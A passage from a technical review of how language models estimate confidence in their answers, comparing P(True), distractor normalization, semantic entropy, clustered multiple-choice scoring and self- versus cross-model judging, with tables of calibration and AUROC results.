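(This is the formula in the paper's appendix. The one in its main text exponentiates P(True) directly, without taking logarithms first. With four distractors and τ = 0.7, that version could never give a score above 0.51, yet the researchers describe the scores as spread between 0 and 1, so they presumably used the appendix version.)

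Unlike temperature scaling, normalization can change the ranking, because the result depends on the distractors as well as on the answer's own P(True). For Llama 3.2-3B, it raised AUROC from 0.673 to 0.694 and lowered ECE to 0.065. But normalization also assumes that only one candidate is right, which P(True) alone does not. A distractor that rewords the correct answer would therefore lower that answer's normalized score.

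SECL then trains the model in small steps as questions arrive:

1. The model answers and states its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9. The program averages over the probabilities of the ten digits to get a finer value.
2. A frozen copy of the original model computes the normalized P(True).
3. If the two values are more than one bin apart on the ten-bin scale, the program sets a target between them. It takes the difference, caps it at 0.15 and moves the stated confidence by half of that. A stated confidence of 0.90 with a normalized score of 0.30 gives a target of 0.825.
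4. The program trains a small set of added weights, about 0.01% to 0.02% of the model's size, toward the target.

To save computation, it trains only in bursts of 50 questions, which start when the model's output probabilities suggest that the kind of question has changed. It trained on 6% to 26% of the questions. The test was a stream of 2,000 questions, 500 each from GSM8K and three multiple-choice sets: MMLU (many academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The table gives ECE and AUROC for each method. The method in the fourth column needed correctness labels to fit the temperature.

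| Model | Stated confidence | Normalized P(True) | Normalized P(True), temperature-scaled | SECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 / 0.510 | 0.065 / 0.694 | 0.029 / 0.692 | 0.050 / 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 / 0.684 | 0.120 / 0.718 | 0.108 / 0.716 | 0.083 / 0.643 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 / 0.558 | 0.141 / 0.650 | 0.037 / 0.647 | 0.056 / 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 / 0.600 | 0.154 / 0.675 | 0.059 / 0.664 | 0.110 / 0.521 |

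SECL reduced the ECE of stated confidence by 56% to 78%, and its ECE was lower than that of the signal it learned from on all four models. But it ranked answers worse than that signal on all four, and worse than the original stated confidence on three. On Phi its AUROC is close to chance. Its Brier scores on Phi and Gemma were 0.251 and 0.254, worse than the roughly 0.22 and 0.25 from always reporting the model's accuracy. Only the temperature-scaled version of normalized P(True) beat this constant baseline on every model. It is the better choice for anyone who has labels, at least if they can run six passes through the model per question. SECL needs between 1.8 and 4.6.

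The claim that SECL needs no labels also needs qualifying. The researchers chose τ separately for each model in preliminary runs, and the chosen value always has the lowest ECE of those they list, but computing ECE requires labels. With τ = 1 for every model, the ECE of normalized P(True) would have been 0.083, 0.195, 0.180 and 0.161, in the order of the table. These are all still lower than the ECE of stated confidence, though only narrowly for Llama 3.1-8B.

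Other tests suggest that the method is somewhat fragile. Reversing the order of the four question sets raised SECL's ECE on every model, to 0.189 for Llama 3.1-8B. On a longer stream of 4,000 questions, Phi's ECE was higher with SECL (0.259) than without it (0.192). For a fifth model, Qwen 2.5-3B, even the best normalized P(True) had a higher ECE than stated confidence, so SECL had no better-calibrated signal to train on. When the last question set required free-text answers instead of multiple choice, normalization lowered ECE only from 0.195 to 0.173, although SECL still reached 0.047.

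It isn't clear why SECL works as well as it does. Hedna and colleagues argue that a trained model inherits the calibration of its training signal. But when they replaced P(True) with self-consistency (the share of ten samples that agree), the trained model's ECE rose to 0.432, even though self-consistency itself had an ECE of 0.093. Something about the training other than the signal's average calibration must also matter.

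### How large the error is without any correction

Most users of P(True) will read the score from a released chat model without examples, training or marked answers. The multilingual study did this with ten models and found a mean ECE between 0.27 and 0.37. Xie and colleagues asked five released models "Is this answer correct?" and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Their results differ greatly between trivia and mathematics.

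| Model | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: ECE | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.2% | 0.255 | 92.5% | 0.069 |
| Qwen3 30B | 73.0% | 0.181 | 96.4% | 0.026 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.4% | 0.411 | 86.1% | 0.121 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.0% | 0.231 | 92.9% | 0.045 |
| GLM-4 9B | 60.5% | 0.315 | 65.4% | 0.137 |

The low ECE on GSM8K may reflect the models' higher accuracy rather than better judgment of their answers. An overconfident model has a lower ECE where it makes fewer mistakes, and the first four models have error rates of only 4% to 14% on GSM8K. AUROC doesn't show better judgment in mathematics, since it ranged from 0.69 to 0.80 on GSM8K and from 0.75 to 0.86 on TriviaQA.

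In another experiment in the same paper, Xie and colleagues had Qwen3-4B look up documents for a TriviaQA question only when its score was below a threshold. It looked up documents for 25.0% of the questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 30.6% at 0.9. So fewer than 6% of the answers had scores between 0.1 and 0.9, and about 69% scored 0.9 or higher. Only 54% of all the answers were correct, so even if all of those scored 0.9 or higher, only about 78% of the high-scoring answers were correct. After supervised training, the same two thresholds led to lookups for 1.6% and 83.5% of the questions, so most scores were now between 0.1 and 0.9.

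An average such as ECE can also understate the error at high confidence, where it matters most. In *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (Woo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote two solutions to a problem, chose the better one and stated their confidence in the choice. This is verbalized confidence rather than P(True), and a choice counted as right if it matched the majority of three judge models. JiuZhang3.0-7B had the lowest ECE of the six models compared on this measure, 0.199. It stated about 50% confidence in 54% of its choices and was right on 49% of those, so the error there was close to zero. In another 44% of its choices, it stated about 98.5% confidence and was right on 58%.

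## Does showing the model several of its samples improve the verdict?

Kadavath and colleagues also tried showing the model several of its own answers before asking about one of them. They drew five samples at temperature 1 and listed them after the question as "brainstormed ideas". The prompt then repeated one of the five as a "possible answer" and asked whether it was True or False. In one example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The list contains James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington, and the model has to judge whether James Monroe is correct. The score is still P(True), but it now depends on the other four samples as well as on the answer being judged.

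Showing the model several of its samples clearly improved self-evaluation on the three tasks with short answers (TriviaQA, Lambada and arithmetic). It helped less on GSM8k and HumanEval. The paper gives the Brier scores and AUROC only as charts, so the exact gains are unknown.

The researchers compared three set-ups: the fixed prompt with a single answer, the fixed prompt with the list, and the list with 20 examples from the test in place of the fixed prompt. The set-up with 20 examples had the best Brier scores. None of the set-ups used 20 examples without the list, so the list's effect can be measured only by comparing the two fixed-prompt set-ups. On GSM8k and HumanEval, answers that scored above 0.5 seemed to be more accurate with the fixed prompt than with 20 examples.

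The list didn't fix calibration by itself. The badly calibrated arithmetic scores described earlier came from prompts that included it.

Later studies sometimes call this version simply P(True), which makes results harder to compare. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025), for example, the model sees its most likely answer and several other samples before it judges the most likely one.

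### Counting repeats or comparing rivals

There are two plausible reasons why the list helps. It shows how often each answer recurs, and a model tends to repeat answers it is sure of. It also supplies rivals. A model that reads "Thomas Jefferson" next to "James Monroe" may find it easier to reject Monroe, even if each name appears only once. (The consistent model described earlier would gain nothing either way, because its verdicts already match its sampling frequencies.)

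A small calculation shows how much repeated answers alone could change the verdict. Suppose a correct answer recurs in 60% of draws and a given wrong answer in 20%, and that the judged answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before the model sees the list. The judged answer is one of the five draws, so only the other four count as evidence. Each match multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. An answer that appears three times among the five has two matches and two mismatches, so its odds are 3 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25, a probability of 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69.

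| Places filled, out of five | Odds of being right | Probability | Probability if some errors are misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 81 | 0.99 | 0.44 |

With these frequencies, a program that only counted matches would reach an AUROC of about 0.88 without any information about the subject. A large improvement from the list therefore may not mean the model is judging the content better.

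The calculation assumes that the draws are independent given whether the answer is right, and that the 60% and 20% rates apply to every question. A misconception breaks this assumption because the same false belief produces every sample. The last column of the table shows the effect if a quarter of the wrong answers being judged are misconceptions, which the model repeats in 90% of draws. An answer that appears in all five samples then has only a 0.44 probability of being correct, lower than one that appears in three. On real questions, many correct answers also recur nearly every time, so unanimity is usually still evidence that an answer is correct, but weaker evidence than the simple calculation implies.

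Errors of this kind are common on hard questions. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, at least 40 of the 50 samples agreed in 77% of the results for GPT-4.1, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for every participant who ran the question.

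Some of that agreement was unrelated to the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 of the questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content as before on only 56% of them. A few questions may also have wrong answer keys. In a smaller check of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, with ten samples for each of 48 questions, 36% of the high-agreement answers were wrong.

TruthfulQA is a difficult test for any method that relies on repeated samples, because its questions target common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured how much five samples per question varied in meaning. The samples varied slightly less when the answer was correct, but the AUROC was only 0.58.

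### Which experiment would separate the two explanations?

The most direct test would keep the same distinct answers in the list and change how often each appears. If the score for "James Monroe" rises when the list contains that answer three times and "Thomas Jefferson" once, the model is using the counts. A second test would list each distinct answer once, so the model sees the alternatives but not their counts. A third would compute the vote share from the same five samples and check whether the model's verdict predicts correctness better than the vote share combined with the single-answer P(True).

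None of the studies discussed here shuffled the counts. The 2022 results can't settle the question, partly because the fixed prompt practically teaches the model to count. The judged answer fills three of the five places in each of the prompt's three solved examples marked True, and one place in each of the three marked False. A model could get all six right by counting repeats, without knowing any arithmetic or history.

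The smaller gain on long answers also doesn't show whether the samples help because the model sees repeats or because it compares the answers. Long solutions rarely match word for word, so repeats are harder to see, but long solutions are also harder to compare.

In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) came closest to testing a deduplicated list in the True/False format. They sampled four answers per question, removed duplicates and asked the model about one answer at a time, with or without showing it the other candidates. The table gives the AUROC for the highest-scoring answer to each question.

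| Model and task | Answer alone | With the other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2 Large, TruthfulQA | 0.738 | 0.688 |
| GPT-3, TruthfulQA | 0.485 | 0.514 |
| PaLM-2 Large, summaries of Reddit posts | 0.523 | 0.552 |

Showing the model rival answers made its verdict worse in the only case where the verdict was useful without them. In the other two cases, the scores stayed close to guessing. This suggests that rivals alone don't reliably help, but the evidence is weak. Ren and colleagues had no condition with the duplicates left in, so they didn't measure whether seeing how often each answer was repeated would have helped. If they removed only identical wordings, paraphrases would still have revealed some repetition. Their prompt also had the model judge whether the answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", not just whether it was true.

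Several studies have compared P(True) with scores that directly measure agreement among samples. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which groups samples by meaning and measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups. If p(c) is the probability of group c, the score is −Σ p(c) log p(c). In the paper's example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two gives 0.33, which better reflects how certain the model is.

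Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted correctness better than P(True) on TriviaQA with the 30-billion-parameter OPT model. They reimplemented P(True) from the 2022 paper and describe it as a method that samples several answers before asking for the verdict. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports that a simpler version of semantic entropy, which uses only the share of samples in each group, also beat P(True) on all five datasets in one comparison. The AUROC was 0.788 against 0.670 on TriviaQA, and 0.840 against 0.790 on the biomedical questions of BioASQ, where the gap was smallest.

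Ding compared vote share with P(True) on 50 GPQA questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for vote share and 0.19 for P(True), but the margins of error were far wider than the difference. Averaging the two rankings gave 0.30, so P(True) added nothing to the ranking in that small sample. These comparisons show that agreement among samples is a strong baseline, but they don't show how a model uses a list of its own samples.

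### Turning the samples into a multiple-choice question

*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the 2022 format, deliberately removes repeated answers. It starts with the model's most probable answer and draws further samples at temperature 0.5. A small language model, trained to recognize whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, then groups the answers by meaning. The method turns these groups into a multiple-choice question with one option per group, plus "None of the above". The confidence score is the probability that the original model gives to the letter of the option containing its first answer.

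Here the alternative answers all appear in one prompt, whereas distractor normalization scores each one separately. The extra option covers the case where every sample is wrong. In earlier experiments by Ren and colleagues, PaLM-2 chose among its own TruthfulQA answers, and the score of the chosen option had an AUROC of 0.532. Adding "None of the above" and using a low probability for it as the sign of confidence raised the AUROC to 0.726.

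Cao and colleagues tested seven open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The table gives AUROC. Semantic entropy and the clustered method both use eight extra samples.

| Model | TriviaQA: P(True) | TriviaQA: semantic entropy | TriviaQA: clustered | Natural Questions: P(True) | Natural Questions: semantic entropy | Natural Questions: clustered |
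|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.832 | 0.833 | 0.927 | 0.729 | 0.809 | 0.846 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.868 | 0.817 | 0.936 | 0.731 | 0.779 | 0.837 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.890 | 0.844 | 0.940 | 0.785 | 0.799 | 0.850 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.886 | 0.844 | 0.935 | 0.799 | 0.812 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.876 | 0.824 | 0.933 | 0.783 | 0.793 | 0.840 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.737 | 0.851 | 0.930 | 0.609 | 0.726 | 0.843 |
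| Gemma-3-27B | 0.789 | 0.831 | 0.924 | 0.659 | 0.708 | 0.821 |

The clustered method was best for every model, and by a wide margin for the Gemma models, whose plain P(True) was poor. Its Brier scores were also lower than those of P(True) throughout. On TriviaQA, they ranged from 0.072 to 0.118, compared with 0.117 to 0.215 for P(True).

This is better evidence than the 2022 results that showing the model rival answers helps, because the model isn't shown how often each answer occurred. But the number of options still indicates how much the samples agreed. If all the samples agree, there are two options, the answer and "None of the above". If there are three rival answers, there are five options. A model that divided its probability evenly among the options would give its answer 0.5 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so its score would track agreement even if it didn't judge the answers.

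The comparison with semantic entropy suggests that agreement is only part of the explanation. The clustered score does much better, even though both methods draw extra samples in the same way and use the same kind of grouping. The rest probably comes from the model's own preference among the options. Cao and colleagues did not test plain vote share, but several of their other baselines are closely related to it. The order of the options does not explain the result, since reversing or randomizing it changed AUROC by at most 0.024.

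They also tried leaving the duplicates in as separate options. On TriviaQA, AUROC for Qwen2.5-32B fell from 0.940 to 0.874, below its AUROC with plain P(True). This isn't a fair test of whether counts help, because the score is the probability of a single letter, and identical options split the probability between them. If an answer fills eight of nine places, its letter may get only about an eighth of the probability that the answer should get.

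### Training agreement into a single verdict

Drawing extra samples for every question takes a lot of compute, so some researchers have tried to train the information from those samples into the model. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried this with Gemma 3 4B. The model answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each. Cacioli set a target confidence for each question based on the number of correct answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten, then fine-tuned the model to state the target confidence along with its answer.

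The preregistered experiment failed. Before training, the model's stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.554. After training, the AUROC was 0.509, and accuracy had fallen from 57.2% to 49.6%. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, the plan restricted training to questions on which its most common answer was correct. That left 1,107 questions, most with a target confidence of 95%, so the model could minimize its training loss by stating high confidence every time.

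Cacioli then dropped the restriction and trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC on new TriviaQA questions rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the targets and not from learning a format. Accuracy was 49.7%, nearly the same as in the failed version, which suggests that something other than the wrong answers in the training data lowered it.

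The trained model almost always stated a probability of either 5% or 95%. Answers it rated at 5% were correct 22.3% of the time, and those it rated at 95% were correct 77.1% of the time, so both ratings were off by 17 or 18 percentage points. The registered plan did not include this second experiment, which used one small model and one training run.

The paper describes the method as compressing self-consistency, but its targets count how many samples are correct rather than how many agree. This requires an answer key and makes the targets close to those Kadavath and colleagues used for P(IK). It also explains the AUROC of 0.999 that Cacioli reports for the ten-sample signal. A question that the model gets wrong all ten times receives the lowest score, whereas agreement would give it the highest if the wrong answer was always the same. No deployed system could compute the 0.999 signal, so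 the reported loss of about 22.5% from compressing it isn't a meaningful comparison. A more useful comparison is with a simple classifier trained on the original model's internal activations, which reached 0.837 at its best setting.

Cao and colleagues trained a similar classifier to predict their clustered score, without using an answer key. It did about as well as a classifier trained on correctness labels on new TriviaQA questions, and substantially better on Natural Questions, which it had not seen in training.

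### What each method costs

Generating the answers takes most of the compute. The verdict is one token, and the model that groups answers by meaning is small. Kuhn and colleagues note that this model compares two answers in less time than the main model takes to generate one token, and that fewer than 20 samples are often enough.

| Method | Answers generated per question | Other work per question | Preparation |
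|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) for one answer | 1 | One verdict | None |
| P(True) with the list | 5 | One verdict | None |
| P(True) with the list and 20 examples | 5 | One verdict after a long prompt | 20 marked answers for each task |
| Semantic entropy | Fewer than 20 | Grouping by meaning | None |
| Clustered multiple choice | 3 to 17 | Grouping and one verdict | None |
| Cacioli's trained confidence | 1 | A few extra tokens | 20,000 sampled answers and an answer key |

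*Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* describes P(True) with 20 examples in the prompt as "an expensive but very strong approach". If each example lists five sampled answers, the prompt contains 100 of them before the real question. That is manageable for trivia, but for GSM8k it means 100 written solutions.

The clustered method needs few samples to do well. With two extra samples instead of eight, its AUROC for Qwen2.5-32B fell only from 0.940 to 0.933 on TriviaQA and from 0.850 to 0.840 on Natural Questions. Three answers per question therefore provide most of the benefit, with about three times as much generation as plain P(True). A system that already draws several samples to vote on them would only need to add the grouping and one more verdict.

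## Is a model a worse judge of its own answers than of others'?

Kadavath and colleagues expected a model's own answers to be harder for it to judge than answers from elsewhere. Later experiments only partly support this. A model does tend to rate its own mistakes as plausible, but how well it judges an answer depends much more on its general ability than on whether it wrote the answer.

A model's own mistakes tend to look plausible to it because it samples more probable answers more often. Suppose it gives the right answer to a question a probability of 0.5, one wrong answer 0.3, and each of 20 other wrong answers 0.01. Suppose also that its P(True) for each answer equals that probability, as in the consistent model described earlier. The average P(True) across the 21 wrong answers is then about 0.02. The average across the wrong answers the model samples is about 0.18, because 60% of those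 samples are the answer with probability 0.3.

Another model may be right just as often but favor a different wrong answer. If it gives that answer a probability of 0.3 and each of the remaining wrong ones 0.01, the first model assigns its mistakes an average P(True) of only 0.016. Each model would then catch the other's mistakes much more easily than its own. This advantage disappears if both models learned the same misconception.

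Authorship might also matter directly, if a model recognized its own writing and rated it more or less likely to be correct for that reason. Kadavath and colleagues thought leaving the author unmarked in the prompt might make self-evaluation harder or at least ambiguous. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports in its title that explicit authorship labels bias judges in both directions.

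### Human-written answers and the model's own samples

In the 2022 study, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated when judging human-written answers, but not when judging its own samples without examples from the task. The human-written answers came from multiple-choice questions in BIG Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. For each question, the researchers asked the model separately about the correct option and one randomly chosen wrong option. Even on these answers, the model was overconfident when it gave probabilities near 0 or 1.

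That contrast doesn't show that authorship matters, because the tasks were different. Half of the human-written answers were correct by design, while the share of the model's own samples that were correct varied with the task. A random wrong option can also be absurd. For example, the paper illustrates its format with a question about the first US president, and one of the options is Michael Jackson, an answer a model is unlikely to sample itself.

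P(True) can also be badly calibrated on text the model didn't write. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested it on 48,680 true and false statements from an existing dataset in eight languages. With the probabilities normalized over "True" and "False", the mean ECE was 0.206 and the mean AUROC was 0.694. The mean Brier score was 0.269, worse than the 0.25 from scoring every statement 0.5. English had the best discrimination (AUROC 0.744) but the worst calibration (ECE 0.236). Calibration was somewhat worse in the multilingual study described earlier, where models judged their own answers, but that study also used different models and tasks.

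### Subtler mistakes or the judge's own?

Kadavath and colleagues also had models of one size judge samples from models of another. They measured AUROC, so the results concern discrimination, not calibration. Samples from smaller models were easier to judge, whatever the size of the judge. Larger models were better judges, even of their own samples.

This result is better explained by stronger models making subtler mistakes, though the researchers cite it as a sign that a model's own samples are hard for it to judge. In arithmetic, a weak model might get the number of digits wrong, while a strong one might get only a single middle digit wrong. If authorship were the main cause, each model would do unusually badly on its own samples, and the smallest judge would have the most trouble with the smallest model's samples, but those were the easiest for it. Authorship could still have a small effect,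 but the cross-evaluation can't show it without comparing models of equal ability.

A clean test would have two equally able models judge the same answers, half of them written by each. Models are rarely exactly equal, but a simple calculation can remove most of the difference. Let AUROC(X, Y) be the result when model X judges answers from model Y. The self-advantage is then

[AUROC(A, A) + AUROC(B, B) − AUROC(A, B) − AUROC(B, A)] / 2.

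If A is a better judge of everything, this raises both an added term and a subtracted term, so the effect cancels. The same happens if A's answers are easier to judge. The result is the average advantage a model has when judging its own answers, or the average disadvantage if it is negative.

### The crossed P(IK) experiment

The 2022 study came close to this design with P(IK), the trained prediction that a model will answer a question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with identical architectures to test whether P(IK) reflects a particular model's knowledge or only how hard the question is for any model. Model A was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and Model B on one copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text.

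The models mostly got the same TriviaQA questions right, so the informative questions were those that only one of them got right. Only A got 650 questions right, and only B got 826 right. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on its own set and 0.408 on B's, while B's was 0.477 on its own set and 0.409 on A's. Each model was only about 0.06 more confident on the questions it alone got right than on those the other alone got right.

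The researchers then trained each model on its own record of right and wrong answers and, separately, on the other model's. This tests whether a model learns to predict its own correctness better than the other model's.

| Trained predictor | Predicting A: AUROC / Brier | Predicting B: AUROC / Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.863 / 0.149 | 0.846 / 0.158 |
| Model B | 0.863 / 0.150 | 0.872 / 0.144 |

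The self-advantage in AUROC is 0.013, all of it from the right-hand column, since the two models predicted A's correctness equally well. This is some evidence for privileged access, meaning information about a model's correctness that is available only to that model. But the effect is small, and the experiment involved only one pair of models.

### Do other models predict correctness just as well?

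Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the clean test on a larger scale. They had models write free-form answers to MMLU questions, and a separate model with access to the correct answers graded them. They then fine-tuned models on roughly 10,000 graded answers from one model at a time and tested them on about 3,500 others. The score is P(True) with "yes" as the label, and the prompt names the model that wrote the answer. In a second condition, they hid the answer and asked whether the named model would get the question right, which is close to P(IK).

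The table gives the average AUROC for each pair of models when they predict themselves and when they predict each other. The last column is the self-advantage, calculated from the published figures.

| Pair of models | Answer | Predicting itself | Predicting the other | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Hidden | 0.755 | 0.743 | +0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Hidden | 0.729 | 0.720 | +0.009 |
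| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | Hidden | 0.738 | 0.733 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Shown | 0.813 | 0.830 | −0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Shown | 0.783 | 0.797 | −0.014 |

With the answer hidden, models were slightly better at predicting themselves, by about as much as in the 2022 experiment. With the answer shown, they were slightly worse. This pattern would fit a model that has a little extra information about which questions it can answer but rates its own mistakes as plausible once it sees them. The differences are close to the noise, though. For example, the paper reports both 0.719 and 0.730 for Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself without the answer.

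The judge's ability made a much larger difference. Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.875, while Llama3-70B reached only 0.788 on the same answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it scores 83.5% on MMLU and Llama scores 78.3%. When they hid the answers, which makes that knowledge less useful, the gap almost closed (0.753 against 0.747).

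After training, the models were as well calibrated on their own answers as on other models' answers. In a comparison of these two models and Gemma3-27B, with the answers shown, the mean ECE was 0.025 both when a model judged its own answers and when it judged those of the other two.

Fine-tuning might erase an advantage the model had beforehand, so Xiao and colleagues also measured plain P(True) for five models judging one another. Each column of the table gives one judge's AUROC scores.

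| Author of the answers | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | **0.633** | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.844 | 0.736 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.553 | **0.695** | 0.720 | 0.823 | 0.693 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.532 | 0.679 | **0.717** | 0.819 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.506 | 0.710 | 0.716 | **0.794** | 0.633 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.520 | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.822 | **0.587** |

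The five self-judgments, in bold, average 0.685, and the 20 others average 0.694. Every model appears equally often as judge and author in both averages, so differences in ability largely cancel out here too. On average, models therefore scored about 0.01 lower when judging their own answers, though the difference varied a good deal between models. Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-8B were worse at judging their own answers than any other model's. Mistral-7B was best at judging its own, but its answers were also the easiest for every other model to judge.

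Qwen3-8B was a far better judge of Gemma3-4B's answers (0.822) than Gemma3-4B itself was (0.587). Qwen3-8B was also the best judge of its own answers, so its advantage didn't come from judging another model's answers.

There is less evidence about calibration without training. In a comparison of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, the ECE was 0.272 and 0.292 when they predicted themselves. It was 0.204 when Llama predicted Qwen and 0.331 when Qwen predicted Llama. The averages, 0.282 and 0.268, are close. (The table's caption doesn't specify whether the judges saw the answers.)

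If a model has little privileged access, records of other models' successes and failures should help predict its own. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including itself. This "generalized correctness model" predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.867 and an ECE of 0.021. A version trained only on Qwen3-8B's own record reached 0.835 and 0.035, but it had only about an eighth as many training examples. In a variant that showed only the chosen option, removing the answering model's name from the prompt lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847.

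The generalized model also did much better than Llama3-70B's own P(True), with an AUROC of 0.849 against 0.584 and an ECE of 0.025 against 0.200. But this compares a trained predictor with an untrained one, so training may explain most of the gap.

These results concern only whether answers are correct. Xiao and colleagues note a continuing debate about whether models have privileged access to other facts about themselves, such as their preferences or sampling temperature. Binder and colleagues, for example, argued in *Looking Inward* (2025) that language models can learn about themselves by introspection.

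### Do judges favor their own wrong answers?

Many studies report that models prefer their own outputs when they compare two answers, a tendency called self-preference. Comparing answers is a different task from P(True), in which the model scores a single answer. The results are also hard to interpret, because a model whose answers are better should prefer them.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore looked at questions where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and the rival answer was better, so choosing its own answer was a mistake. But the judge may make that mistake only because the question is too hard for it. To account for this, they replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the rival answer unchanged. They measured self-preference as the extra probability the judge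 gave to its own wrong answer compared with the other model's.

They applied this to 37,448 comparisons that reproduced four earlier studies and concluded that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. The table shows some of their results on MMLU.

| Judge | Probability of voting for its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
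| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama3.2-3B | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Llama3.3-70B | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma2-27B | 43.2% | 0.9 points |

Llama3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers about a third of the time, but it did the same for other models' wrong answers, so this reflects poor judgment rather than self-preference. The two largest models in the table did favor their own wrong answers, but these estimates rest on only 50 and 58 questions because the models made few mistakes.

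Self-preference also varied with the task. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, the excess was negative for seven of the eleven judges. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' inferior summaries.

One objection is that a strong judge's own mistakes may be more convincing than those of the models it is compared with. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacement answers with the same mistake, and separately by using only models of similar accuracy. Both checks gave results consistent with the main analysis, but less precise. If the remaining preference persists when both answers contain the same error, a shared false belief can't fully explain it. The judge may prefer its own answer because the phrasing is familiar, without recognizing who wrote it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier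 work that links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model.

Asking the judge to reason first does not reliably reduce self-preference. An earlier study had found a reduction, but with the new baseline the effect was inconsistent, and self-preference seemed to increase in Qwen models.

A judge's win rate for its own answers doesn't show whether it is biased, because the rate also depends on how good the answers are. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank medical answers, including their own, by quality. Pooled over all the judges, the bias toward a judge's own answer was 1.22 ranks. But a judge called Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competing answers even though it had the most negative bias in scoring them. Qwen 3.5 122B inflated its own scores more than almost any other judge, yet its answers beat only 30.2% of competitors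 because they were weak.

### Does a judge from another model family help?

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, used 37 models and nine benchmarks to compare self-judgment with judgment by other models from the same family and by models from different families. The judges reasoned before answering "correct" or "incorrect", so the study measured whether they accepted or rejected answers and did not measure the calibration of P(True).

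Their main measure, verifier gain, is the accuracy of the answers the judge accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 54% of all answers are right and accepted, and 12% are wrong and accepted, so 82% of the accepted answers are right and the gain is 22 points. If the judge accepts 60% of the wrong answers instead, the gain falls to 9 points.

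Judges from other families produced the largest gains and self-judgment the smallest. Models that solved problems better were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues also compared models' solutions using numerical representations of the texts. Judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own, both within and across families. This fits the idea that models with similar beliefs miss the same errors.

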